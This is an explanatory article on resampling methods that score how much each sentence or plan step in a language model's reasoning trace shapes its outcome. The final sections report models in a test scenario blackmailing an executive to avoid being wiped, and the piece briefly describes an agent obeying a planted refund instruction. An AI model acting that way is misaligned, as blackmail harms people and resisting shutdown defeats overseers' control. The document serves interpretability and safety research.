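# Measuring how much each step of a plan matters by resampling

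## What does it mean for one step of a plan to matter?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling routine draws one at random. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. This text, called the reasoning trace, often contains plans, which are sentences that set out what to compute, check or do next. Some of these sentences affect the final result, while others could be quite different without changing it. Researchers tell them apart by regenerating parts of the text many times and measuring how the results change.

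Reading the trace is a poor way to tell which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a competition geometry problem. One sentence in the model's trace raises a possible error in the problem setup, and a later one raises a possible error in the coordinates of point A. Both look like routine self-checking. The first did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second exposed a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

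A single trace cannot show which step made the difference, because each token is sampled at random and one prompt can yield many traces. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking a model who the current British head of state is. If the model happens to write that the current year is 2021, it names Queen Elizabeth; if it writes 2024, it names King Charles. Someone who sees only the 2021 trace knows that the year came before the answer, but not whether the answer depended on it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Thought Branches* that researchers should study the whole distribution of traces that could follow a prompt. That distribution is too large to write out in full, but researchers can sample from it by running the model repeatedly.

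### Steps, prefixes and rollouts

A step is the unit that receives a score. It may be a sentence or paragraph of a trace, or one instruction in a plan. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) scores sentences, while Du and colleagues split traces at blank lines, which gives some long traces more than a thousand steps. A plan step is one that specifies what to do next.

The prefix is the prompt together with all the text up to a chosen point. A rollout is one complete continuation from that prefix to the final answer or action. If an experimenter samples 100 rollouts from one prefix, and 60 end in answer A and 40 in answer B, the estimated outcome distribution at that point is 60% A and 40% B. Extending the prefix by one step and sampling again gives a second distribution. Most of the scores in this field are calculated from the difference between two such distributions.

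One common way to put a number on the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a distribution *P* and a distribution *Q* over the same answers *a*, it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely before a step, and A has a probability of 90% after it. With the earlier distribution as *P*, the divergence is about 0.51. It would also be 0.51 if the step had lowered A to 10%, so the divergence does not measure whether the step helped or hurt. The value also depends on which distribution is *P*. With the later distribution as *P*, the shift from 50% to 90% gives about 0.37.

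### Plans a model writes and plans it receives

A model can write its own plan or receive one. When it writes a plan in its trace, each sentence is a random draw that could have come out differently. A person or program can also give a plan to an agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The agent did not write those instructions, so an experimenter cannot resample a step by having the agent generate it again. Experimenters usually edit or remove the step instead and rerun the agent.

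A step of a plan matters if it affects the result, whether or not the agent obeys it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a system that repairs software, under eight versions of the plan in its prompt. The standard version tells the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. Without any plan, agents built on Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still went through much of the same sequence, presumably out of habits from training. An agent that does what an instruction says may therefore have done the same without it. DeepSeek-V3 often skipped the instruction to reproduce the bug, yet it repaired fewer programs once that instruction was gone.

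This matters to anyone who supervises an agent by reading its plan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to make an agent's planning logic comprehensible to reviewers. But a reviewer learns little from approving a plan if its steps do not govern what the agent does next, and there is reason to doubt that they do. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models declare a plan, then passed it to a general-purpose executor that was not required to follow it. A rule-based check counted a run as faithful if the declared steps appeared in order, with extra actions allowed between them. Between 12% and 68% of runs passed, depending on the model and the benchmark, and runs with longer plans passed less often.

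### Four ways to test a step

To find out what a step does, an experimenter can stop the model there and force an answer, alter the step, delete it, or resample it. These tests often give different results, largely because they measure different things.

To force an answer, the experimenter cuts the trace after a step and appends a phrase that makes the model answer at once. This shows which answer the text so far supports. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential study from the AI company Anthropic, used this method after every sentence of traces that averaged four sentences. The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

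Forced answers can miss the importance of early sentences in longer traces. Suppose an early sentence sets up a calculation that the model reliably carries out forty sentences later. An answer forced before the calculation will be wrong whether or not the trace includes the early sentence, so that sentence gets no credit for the calculation. Bogdan and colleagues found that forced answers gave the highest scores to sentences that compute something. When they let the model finish its reasoning instead, the high scores went to sentences that plan or express doubt.

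An experimenter can alter what a step states and check whether the answer changes, which tests whether the model uses that content. Lanham and colleagues had a second model write a mistaken version of one sentence, then let the original model continue reasoning from it. More recent studies make mechanical edits. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) swaps plus for minus and raises numbers by one, keeping the step the same length. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) shifts the numbers by small random amounts and classes steps with minimal effect as decorative. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaces the step with unrelated text from another trace. Across 1,733 cases of the kind of step being tested, this replacement changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although it lowered accuracy by almost nine points on one graph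 reasoning benchmark.

A null result of this kind is hard to interpret, because the step may not have mattered or the model may have detected that the new text was out of place and continued as before. Macar and colleagues compared the two kinds of replacement in a test scenario where models can resort to blackmail. Off-policy sentences, which the model would not plausibly have written at that point, had effects close to zero. On-policy sentences with the same intended meaning, which the model generated from the same prefix, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

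Deleting a step tests whether the outcome stays the same without it when everything else is left in place. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies this test to pieces of information in a prompt, removing one piece at a time and sampling four new answers without it. Information that only supports an answer the model would have given anyway counts as having no influence. That is correct when the question is whether the outcome depends on the information, even if the model used it internally.

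Redundancy among the steps of a trace makes it hard to measure a step's importance by deleting it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) removed or replaced single steps and left the rest of the chain intact, which had little effect in the vast majority of cases. Its explanation is that the model can recover the answer from the remaining steps, which already contain what the missing one led to. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, also rejects deletion for agent runs because it puts the system in a state that its normal operation would not produce. That objection is weaker for removing an instruction from a plan in the prompt, since a plan with one fewer instruction is still an ordinary plan.

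**Resampling the step** means cutting the trace just before the step and having the same model continue to the end many times, then doing the same from just after the step. Comparing the two batches shows how much it mattered that the model wrote this step rather than another it might have written there. No outside text enters the trace, and later reasoning can adapt to the new step. But if the model would write nearly the same step every time, the two batches will look alike even if the later text depends heavily on that step.

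Bigelow and colleagues did this token by token with GPT-3.5. At each position they took up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. One question depended on identifying an actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the name Mia Sara appeared in the trace. From there, almost every continuation ended in the wrong name. The analysis found at least one such turning point in 63% of the traces for a letter-puzzle task and in none for a coin-flip task. Analyzing a single trace took about a million tokens, which cost roughly two dollars at the time, so the study covered only 30 questions per task. Bogdan and colleagues later worked with sentences instead, which leaves far fewer points to sample from.

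### Total and direct effects

A step can affect the outcome directly or by changing what the model writes or does afterwards. The step's total effect includes both. Its direct effect is what it contributes when all later steps are held fixed.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that reads a message with a planted instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The decision has a large total effect because a different decision would probably have prevented the refund. But it has no direct effect, because if the refund call is held fixed, the money goes out whatever the agent decided.

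Mahale gives an example in which a step has both kinds of effect. A retrieval step returns 1 or 0 with equal probability. A later tool call copies that value nine times out of ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the two values. In the run under study, both were 1, so the outcome was 1. Redrawing the retrieval and letting the tool call respond gives an average outcome of 0.5, a total effect of −0.5. Redrawing the retrieval while holding the tool call at 1 gives an average outcome of 0.75, a direct effect of −0.25. The remaining −0.25 comes from the change in the tool call's value.

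Resampling measures the total effect, because the model rewrites everything after the cut. For plans, this is usually the quantity of interest. The sentence "first convert the number to decimal" contains no result, so it can contribute only through the calculation it leads to. Direct effects are more useful for tracing which sentences directly influence which others, and Bogdan and colleagues estimate them by blocking the model's attention to a sentence. Holding later steps fixed can also pair a redrawn step with later steps that the system would rarely have produced. In Mahale's chain, when the redrawn retrieval is 0, the system would have made the fixed tool call only one time in ten.

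### What "counterfactual" means here

Studies of this kind often call their scores counterfactual, but the word has a stricter meaning in the framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. There, intervening means changing something and observing what happens in new samples, while a counterfactual describes what would have happened in one particular run, with the same chance events, if one thing had been different. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, point out that research on language models often uses these terms loosely. Their method recovers random draws that could have produced a given text and reuses them after a change to the model. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a similar construction to ask how a finished story would have gone if its protagonist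 had been called Captain Maeve.

In resampling work, "counterfactual" means a comparison between two sampled distributions. Under Pearl's classification, this comparison is interventional rather than counterfactual. It shows how outcomes shift on average when the step is present, but not how a particular run would have ended without it.

Both sides of the comparison need to be distributions. Mahale adds a coin toss to the chain that comes before the retrieval and has no path to the outcome. Redrawing the toss also redraws the retrieval, so the average outcome falls to 0.5. Compared with the single observed outcome of 1, the irrelevant toss appears to have an effect of −0.5, the same as the retrieval. Comparing rollouts from just before a step with rollouts from just after it fixes this. The average is 0.5 both before and after the toss, so the toss has an effect of zero, while the average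 rises from 0.5 to 0.95 across the retrieval.

Replaying the run with its chance events fixed also gives the toss a score of exactly zero, but it can miss a step that matters. In the one run out of ten where the tool call reverses the retrieval, the two values always average 0.5, so changing the retrieval appears to do nothing. Exact replay is also hard with commercial models because, as Shah notes, their output can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Resampling requires only that the model can continue from a chosen prefix.

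## How does resampling measure one step's influence?

Resampling needs only a model that can continue from a prefix, so an experimenter can score a whole trace by repeating the same operation at every sentence. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues give a complete procedure that measures how far each sentence shifts the distribution of final answers. They call the sentences with outsized effects "thought anchors".

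### From rollouts to a score

Take a trace made up of sentences $S_1, S_2, \ldots, S_M$ that ends in an answer. To score sentence $S_i$, the experimenter samples 100 rollouts from just before it and another 100 from just after it. Each rollout in the first batch begins with a newly sampled sentence $T_i$ where $S_i$ used to be. If $A'$ stands for the answers in the batch without $S_i$ and $A$ for the answers in the batch with it, the resampling importance of the sentence is

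$$D\big[\,p(A')\,\|\,p(A)\,\big].$$

The batch that starts just after one sentence also starts just before the next, so it counts toward both sentences' scores. A trace of 144 sentences, about the average length in the study, needs roughly 14,500 rollouts.

The formula treats every distinct answer as a separate outcome, so a sentence that moves the model from one wrong answer to another gets a positive score even though accuracy doesn't change. The score also climbs steeply when a sentence nearly rules out an answer, because the later distribution is in the denominator. With only two possible answers, a sentence that raises accuracy from 45% to 90% scores about 0.63, and one that raises it from 45% to 99% scores about 1.85. If an answer appears in the first batch but never in the second, the divergence is infinite. Anyone computing it from a finite number of rollouts has to adjust for this,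 for instance by adding a small amount to every count.

### Filtering out replacements that say the same thing

A model that has just written "let me convert this to decimal" will often write something very similar when it gets another try. Rollouts that begin with such a near-copy reveal little about what the sentence contributes, since the sentence is still there in other words. Bogdan and colleagues drop these rollouts from the batch without $S_i$ and compare only the remainder with the batch that contains $S_i$. This gives the counterfactual importance,

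$$D\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big],$$

where $T_i \not\approx S_i$ means that the replacement differs in meaning from the original.

To measure the difference in meaning, they use an embedding model, a small neural network that converts a sentence into a list of numbers (384 of them in this case). Sentences with similar meanings tend to get lists that point in similar directions when treated as vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is

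$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8. That number is the median over all pairs of original and replacement sentences in the study's data.

Because the 0.8 cut-off is the median, it classes about half of all replacements as different no matter how much they actually differ, so it is not an independent standard for sameness of meaning. A dataset with more varied replacements would have a lower median. Sentences that plan or express uncertainty drew different replacements more often than sentences that compute something or restate the problem. For a very predictable sentence, fewer than ten of the 100 rollouts may pass the filter, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score then varies a lot by chance.

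### A worked example

Suppose a trace contains a plan sentence, and 90% of the rollouts that start after it reach the right answer, but only 45% of the rollouts that start before it do. In 40% of the rollouts that start before it, the model writes the same plan in other words, and 90% of these reach the right answer. In the other 60%, the model writes something else, and only 15% of these reach the right answer. The overall rate is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.45.

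For simplicity, treat all wrong answers as one outcome. The resampling importance is then

$$0.45\,\ln\frac{0.45}{0.90}+0.55\,\ln\frac{0.55}{0.10}\approx 0.63$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The counterfactual importance uses only the 60% with a different replacement:

$$0.15\,\ln\frac{0.15}{0.90}+0.85\,\ln\frac{0.85}{0.10}\approx 1.55.$$

The filter more than doubles the score, because the near-copies had made the "before" batch more like the "after" batch. The filter raises the score more when the sentence is more predictable. If the model repeated the plan in 90% of the rollouts instead of 40%, accuracy before the sentence would be 82.5%, and the unfiltered score would drop to about 0.03, while the filtered score would still be 1.55.

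An appendix to *Thought Anchors* describes the bias as running the other way. It warns that the unfiltered score may overestimate the importance of sentences that come out much the same each time. A little algebra shows when that could happen. Let $s$ be the share of replacements that count as the same as the original. The distribution before the sentence is a mixture, $p_{\text{before}} = s\,p_{\text{same}} + (1-s)\,p_{\text{diff}}$, and because the KL divergence is convex,

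$$D(p_{\text{before}}\|p_{\text{after}})\;\le\; s\,D(p_{\text{same}}\|p_{\text{after}})+(1-s)\,D(p_{\text{diff}}\|p_{\text{after}}).$$

If replacements with the same meaning lead to the same answers as the original, the term with $p_{\text{same}}$ is zero, and the unfiltered score is at most $(1-s)$ times the filtered one, a ceiling of 0.93 in the example. The unfiltered score can be larger than the filtered one only if the replacements classed as the same lead to answers further from the original's than the replacements classed as different do.

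This is most likely to happen with calculations. An embedding model will probably rate two lines of arithmetic as very similar if they differ by one digit, even though one of them is wrong. Suppose a correct calculation leads to the right answer 90% of the time. When it is resampled, 95% of the replacements look nearly identical to it, but some contain a slip, so as a group they lead to the right answer only 60% of the time. The other 5% start with something else, such as a different term of the sum, and lead to the right answer 90% of the time. The filter removes the near-identical replacements, including those whose slips show why the calculation matters, so the filtered score is zero. The unfiltered score is about 0.28, which is larger, as the appendix warns, but also more accurate.

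When the resampled sentences that closely resemble the original also mean the same thing, the unfiltered score is lower than the filtered one. Which score to use depends on the purpose. Resampling importance, the unfiltered score, measures how much of the remaining uncertainty about the answer the model settled by writing this sentence when it did. It is small for a plan that the model almost always writes, because that plan does not explain why some runs succeed and others fail. Counterfactual importance, the filtered score, compares the content of the sentence with other things the model might have written there, even if it rarely writes them, so it can be high for a plan that appears in nearly every run.

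### The effect of one sentence on a later one

The same rollouts can show which later sentences a given sentence brings about. For a sentence $S_i$ and a later sentence $S^{\text{fut}}$ in the original trace, Bogdan and colleagues define

$$\text{importance}(S_i \to S^{\text{fut}})=P(S^{\text{fut}}\text{ occurs}\mid S_i\text{ kept})-P(S^{\text{fut}}\text{ occurs}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i).$$

A rollout rarely repeats a later sentence word for word, so the experimenter looks for a sentence with a similar meaning. They find the sentence in the rollout most similar to $S^{\text{fut}}$ and count it as an occurrence if the cosine similarity is above 0.8. Unlike the KL divergence, the influence score has a sign, which is positive if the earlier sentence makes the later one more likely and negative if it makes it less likely.

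In one of the study's traces, the problem is to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence, "Starting with the 4's", by 0.39. The model then counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so it got a difference of 89 instead of 90. The sentence that adds up the 4s lowered the probability of a later recheck of the hundreds place by 0.22. A remark that the difference seemed quite large raised the probability of several later checks by 0.25 to 0.32, but the checks did not correct the miscount and the final answer was wrong.

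These numbers depend heavily on the matching rule. The late recheck of the hundreds place raised the probability of the trace's final-answer sentence by 0.41. But a sentence that gives 90 as the answer would probably match one that gives 89, so the answer 89 did not necessarily become 41 percentage points more likely. Longer rollouts also contain more sentences that could match, so a remark may appear to cause many separate checks only because it makes the model keep working.

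The pseudocode in the paper also differs from the formula, because it compares the rollouts that keep $S_i$ with *all* the rollouts that resample it, including those that produce a near-copy. Suppose influence is measured as a difference between two probabilities, and a later sentence occurs in 80% of rollouts with a plan and 20% of rollouts with a different sentence instead. The formula gives 0.60. If 40% of the replacements repeat the plan, and the later sentence follows those copies 80% of the time, the pseudocode gives 0.36. Anyone who reuses these scores should check which version produced them.

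### Planning and doubt score highest

In the June 2025 version of the paper, Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions, and picked ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each, they took one trace with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. They left out the last part of each trace, where more than 98% of rollouts already gave the same answer.

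Choosing problems that the model solves only some of the time makes effects easier to find. If the model solved a problem every time, resampling would hardly change the outcome distribution, and every sentence would score close to zero. The results therefore apply to these harder problems and are weak evidence of how the model handles easy ones.

OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories by function. The most common was active computation (algebra and arithmetic), with about 33% of sentences. Fact retrieval, such as recalling a formula, made up 20%. Plan generation, where the model states or decides what to do, made up about 16%. Another 14% were uncertainty management, which covers expressions of confusion and decisions to go back and reconsider.

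Plan generation and uncertainty management sentences had the highest counterfactual importance on average, well above computations and recalled facts, which were more common. Bogdan and colleagues take this as evidence that high-level organizing sentences shape a trace and that much of the arithmetic follows from them. They repeated the experiment on the same problems with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model from the same family, and found a similar ranking.

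Part of the difference between categories could come from a sentence's position in the trace. Early sentences can change the outcome more, because less is settled when the model writes them. Sentences that set up the problem come near the start and had moderate to high scores, while self-checks and statements of the final answer come later and had low scores. A stricter test would compare plans and computations at the same point in a trace.

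The ranking may also be specific to mathematics, since twenty mathematics traces cannot show that planning matters most in reasoning generally. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* adapted the code to legal reasoning, where the outcome is a verdict of guilty or innocent. In that task, the facts the model brings up might matter more than how it organizes its work.

### Why forced answers favor computation

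Bogdan and colleagues also scored the same traces by forcing 100 immediate answers after each sentence. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the KL divergence between the distributions of answers forced just before and just after it. Active computation scored highest on this measure.

The two methods assign influence to different steps. Forced answers change most during the arithmetic, when the result appears in the text, whereas rollouts change most at the decision to do the arithmetic, because the model can then carry it out and usually does.

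There is also a mathematical reason why predictable arithmetic gets no credit from unfiltered resampling. The accuracy just before a sentence is the average of the accuracies that would follow each possible next sentence, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. If the model is certain to write one line, that average has a single term, so the accuracy before the line equals the accuracy after it. The same holds for the probability of each answer, so the resampling importance is zero. This rule does not apply to forced answers, whose accuracy can jump from 5% to 90% at a line the model was certain to write.

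The argument does not fully explain why computations score low on *counterfactual* importance, which excludes near-copies. When the model writes something other than the original computation, it must often reach the same answers anyway. It may do the computation a sentence later, or make a mistake and then correct it. Macar and colleagues point out that removed content may reappear later in the trace. Bogdan and colleagues did not formally examine how the model corrects its own errors, so their data don't show how much of the effect comes from doing the computation later and how much from correcting mistakes.

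The filter may add to the gap. Replacements for a computation were usually other computations. If some had the same form but a wrong digit, the filter would have discarded many of them as near-copies, along with the wrong answers they caused. How often this happened depends on how often the model makes such arithmetic errors, not on how important planning is. Comparing the numbers in two sentences as well as their embeddings would remove this uncertainty.

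### The case of 66666 in base 16

One trace shows the disagreement in detail. The problem is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has when written in base 2. The correct answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which gives 20 bits for five digits, but the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and its initial zero is dropped.

The model starts with the shortcut. It counts five digits, multiplies by four, and concludes by sentence 11 that the number has 20 bits. In sentence 12 it considers checking this by converting the number or looking for a leading zero. In sentence 13 it proposes calculating the decimal value and then finding how many bits that value needs. Over the next twenty sentences it obtains 419,430. This lies between $2^{18}$ = 262,144 and $2^{19}$ = 524,288, so the number has 19 bits, which the model concludes in sentence 41.

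Rollout accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model committed to the shortcut. It then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed a specific calculation. No other sentence in the trace had a higher counterfactual importance. A reader might well have picked sentence 12 instead, because it mentions both the conversion and the leading zero that turns out to explain the error.

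Forced answers don't reveal the role of sentence 13. At that point the only answer in the text is 20, and the proposal to convert the number doesn't change it. The number 19 appears 28 sentences later, at the end of the calculation that starts with sentence 13.

Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences the model wrote when they resampled sentence 13. Two led to the correct answer. One of these proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the other proposed converting it step by step. Three led to a wrong answer, even though one of them wrote out the first digit as 0110, including the leading zero. The proposal to convert to decimal is nearly the same plan as the original sentence, and the filter is meant to remove such replacements. Each example is a single rollout, so the list doesn't measure how well each alternative works.

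The model did not settle on an answer immediately after the turn at sentence 13. After reaching 19, which conflicted with its earlier answer, it repeated the whole conversion and gave leading zeros as a possible explanation for the difference. It then briefly returned to 20 bits before comparing the two answers again. The rollouts did not all end correctly until after sentence 73. A sentence can therefore score high even if the model could still go wrong for many sentences afterwards.

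### Weak agreement with measures based on attention

Bogdan and colleagues compared the resampling scores with two measures taken from inside the model. Both use attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. The model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of weights over the earlier text. Some heads, which the paper calls receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. One of the two measures, the receiver-head score, is the attention a sentence gets from these heads.

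Resampling measures a sentence's total effects. For the other measure, which estimates direct effects, the experimenters block all attention from later tokens to the sentence and record how much the model's predictions change at each later sentence.

They compared the measures using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the sentences in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Receiver-head scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with a sentence's resampled effect on later sentences. For pairs of sentences, the effects found by blocking attention had an average correlation of 0.20 with the effects found by resampling. The correlation between the two attention-based measures was 0.19.

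The agreement is weak, but it is unlikely to be due to chance, since the first of these correlations was positive in 18 of the 20 traces and the second in 19. With a correlation of 0.22, if two sentences are picked at random from a trace, the one with the higher receiver-head score also has the larger resampled effect about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This estimate assumes that the scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions.

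Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial, given that the resampling scores contain random noise and the methods measure partly different kinds of influence. In support of this view, the correlation between blocking attention and resampling rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Less can happen between these sentences, so the correlation should be higher for them if indirect effects explain some of the difference between the methods. But both kinds of effect may also fade with distance, which would produce some correlation even if the methods identified different sentences as important.

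The measures agree better about categories than about single sentences. Receiver heads attend most to planning, uncertainty and self-checking, and little to computation. This mostly matches the resampling results, except that self-checking has low counterfactual importance. A model may attend to a check that confirms an earlier result, which leaves the answer unchanged.

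## What if the model writes the removed step again later?

Counterfactual importance excludes a rollout if its first new sentence repeats the removed one. But it includes a rollout that starts differently and returns to the same idea three sentences later, and counts it as a case without the idea. This makes the batches with and without the idea look more alike than they should, so the idea's score is too low.

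Suppose a model makes a threat in 80% of the rollouts that contain a certain plan and in 10% of those that never contain it. An experimenter cuts the trace before the plan sentence and uses only rollouts that begin with a different sentence. In 60% of these, the model writes the plan again later, and 80% of those rollouts end in a threat. The other 40% never contain the plan, and 10% of those end in a threat. The overall threat rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%, which gives a counterfactual importance of about 0.20. If none of the rollouts had contained the plan, the rate would have been 10% and the score about 1.15.

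The model is likely to write a removed plan again later, because whatever led it to the plan is still in the prefix. If the situation strongly favors one plan, the model will usually find it again, so removing it once will show very little about how much it matters.

### Removing an idea until it stays away

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues remove the idea again each time it comes back. Their procedure works as follows:

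1. Cut the trace just before the target sentence and let the model continue to the end.
2. Use an embedding model to find the new sentence that is closest in meaning to the target.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, cut the text at that sentence, keep everything before it, and let the model continue from there.
4. Repeat until no new sentence is above the threshold, or until the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds.

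The number of rounds measures the sentence's resilience. Suppose the target is a plan to email an executive. After the first cut, the model writes the plan again nine sentences later. After the second, it writes the plan again near the end of the trace, and after the third, the plan doesn't reappear. The published pseudocode would give this sentence a resilience of 2, the number of times the plan came back. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues define resilience as the number of interventions needed, which would be 3. When many scores are as low as 1, it is worth checking which definition was used.

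Counterfactual++ importance compares the outcomes of traces that have gone through this process with the outcomes when the sentence stays in. In the notation of the earlier formulas, it is

$$D\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big],$$

where $T_i, T_{i+1}, \ldots$ are the sentences the model writes after the cut. This stricter score puts the condition on every later sentence and not only on $T_i$. In the example above, it would be 1.15 rather than 0.20.

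An idea can be resilient without being important. When a task consists of answering emails, the model will probably rewrite a sentence like "let me look at the next email" every time it is removed, whatever the model ends up doing. Resilience measures how hard it is to keep an idea out of the trace, while counterfactual++ importance measures the effect of keeping it out.

Resilience also depends on how much text follows the sentence. The loop searches all the new text for a match, so a longer continuation is more likely to contain an accidental one. If each new sentence had a 2% chance of resembling the target by accident, the loop would find at least one match in 18% of continuations with ten sentences and in 64% with fifty. A sentence near the start of a trace would therefore seem more resilient than the same sentence near the end. The threshold adds to the uncertainty, because Macar and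 colleagues set it to the median similarity in their data, much as Bogdan and colleagues did with their cut-off of 0.8.

### Stated motives in a blackmail scenario

The main test of these measures uses a scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of whether models that work for a company would act against it. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a fictional firm's emails. It learns from them that the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, is going to wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. The emails also suggest that nobody else can stop the wipe in time. In at least some runs, most of the 16 models in the study threatened to reveal the affair unless Johnson called off the wipe. Some wrote sentences such as "Self-preservation is critical" in their reasoning, so a reader might conclude that they blackmailed him to survive.

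Macar and colleagues tested whether such sentences affect the decision. They took 20 traces from each of four reasoning models (a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Nvidia's Llama-3.1 Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1) and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini classified the responses, which ranged from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

GPT-4.1-mini also sorted the sentences in the traces by function. Self-preservation sentences state that the model should survive or must prevent the wipe. Leverage identification sentences point out something the model could exploit, such as the affair. Plan generation sentences set out a course of action. Other categories cover assessments of the situation, remarks about time pressure, and the text of the action.

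Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience (their content disappeared for good after about one to four interventions) and the lowest counterfactual++ importance (about 0.001 to 0.003). Plan generation and leverage identification scored higher on both measures. The categories had scored about the same on ordinary counterfactual importance, so the plan sentences stood out only when the experimenters kept their content out of the whole trace.

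If blackmail happens half the time, a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 corresponds to a change of about two to four percentage points in its frequency. By chance alone, two batches of 100 rollouts from the same fifty-fifty distribution would diverge by about 0.01 on average. Scores below that suggest that nearly all rollouts in most batches had the same outcome, or that the calculation smoothed the counts. The ranking of the categories is therefore more informative than the exact values.

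Macar and colleagues developed the stricter score after they saw flat results from the ordinary one, so the ranking did not confirm a prediction made in advance. They attributed the flat results to ideas returning after removal, but those results could also have meant that the categories did not differ. Two details support the finding about self-preservation. Adding self-preservation sentences to traces also had an effect close to zero, and that test does not depend on keeping an idea out. The labeling rules also put plan sentences that emphasized survival in the self-preservation category, which should have raised the category's score if it had any effect.

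### Stated motives and actual causes

The result shows that writing about survival has little effect on what these models do in this scenario. The prospect of being wiped could still influence them, because the emails about it are in the prompt of every rollout, and resampling changes only the text after the prompt. Macar and colleagues found that a hint in a prompt can steer a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it, in which case there is no sentence about the hint to remove.

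To test the threat itself, an experimenter has to change the prompt, as Anthropic did in the original study. DeepSeek-R1 resorted to blackmail in 79% of runs when the company planned to replace the model and also had goals that conflicted with the model's. It did so in 66% of runs when the company planned to replace it with a model that had the same goals. In a control version with neither a threat nor a conflict, none of the models resorted to blackmail. The threat alone was therefore enough to make DeepSeek-R1 resort to blackmail in most runs, although it had almost no effect on Qwen3-235B. Both sets of results can be right, because the emails may lead a model straight to looking for leverage and making a plan, without a sentence about survival in between.

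Even a large effect of the threat doesn't show that a model wants to survive. Anthropic could not determine how much of the behavior came from such a desire, how much from faulty reasoning that the company would be better off keeping the model, and how much from suspicion of the setup. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an informal test by the commentator Wyatt Walls, which suggested that the self-preservation behavior depended on a single line in the prompt about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Macar and colleagues' prompt has a similar line, which tells the model to think about that ability before it chooses a strategy. The models may have written about survival partly because the prompt raised the subject, which would help explain why those sentences were so easy to remove.

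Macar and colleagues offer a reason to draw a stronger conclusion from the result. They argue that in a complicated situation, a model has to write down its goals and intermediate conclusions because it can't do all the necessary computation in a single pass. If so, a motive that mattered should appear in the text and affect what follows. This argument is more convincing for a plan with several parts than for a motive, since reacting to a threat in the prompt may take very little computation.

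They call their finding suggestive rather than definitive, but in an appendix they go further and describe the self-preservation sentences as rationalization after the fact. That would mean the model's decision leads it to write the sentences. Removing the sentences can't test this, because it measures only their effect on what comes later.

In *Why Did My Model Do That*, Aditya and Gerson also found stated reasons unreliable when they tested a model by changing its prompt. Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors, and the company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model raised the alarm in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered this to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change, even though ethics was not the reason the model cited most often. Some causes had a visible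 effect only after stronger ones were removed. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once the experimenters had removed several other reasons.

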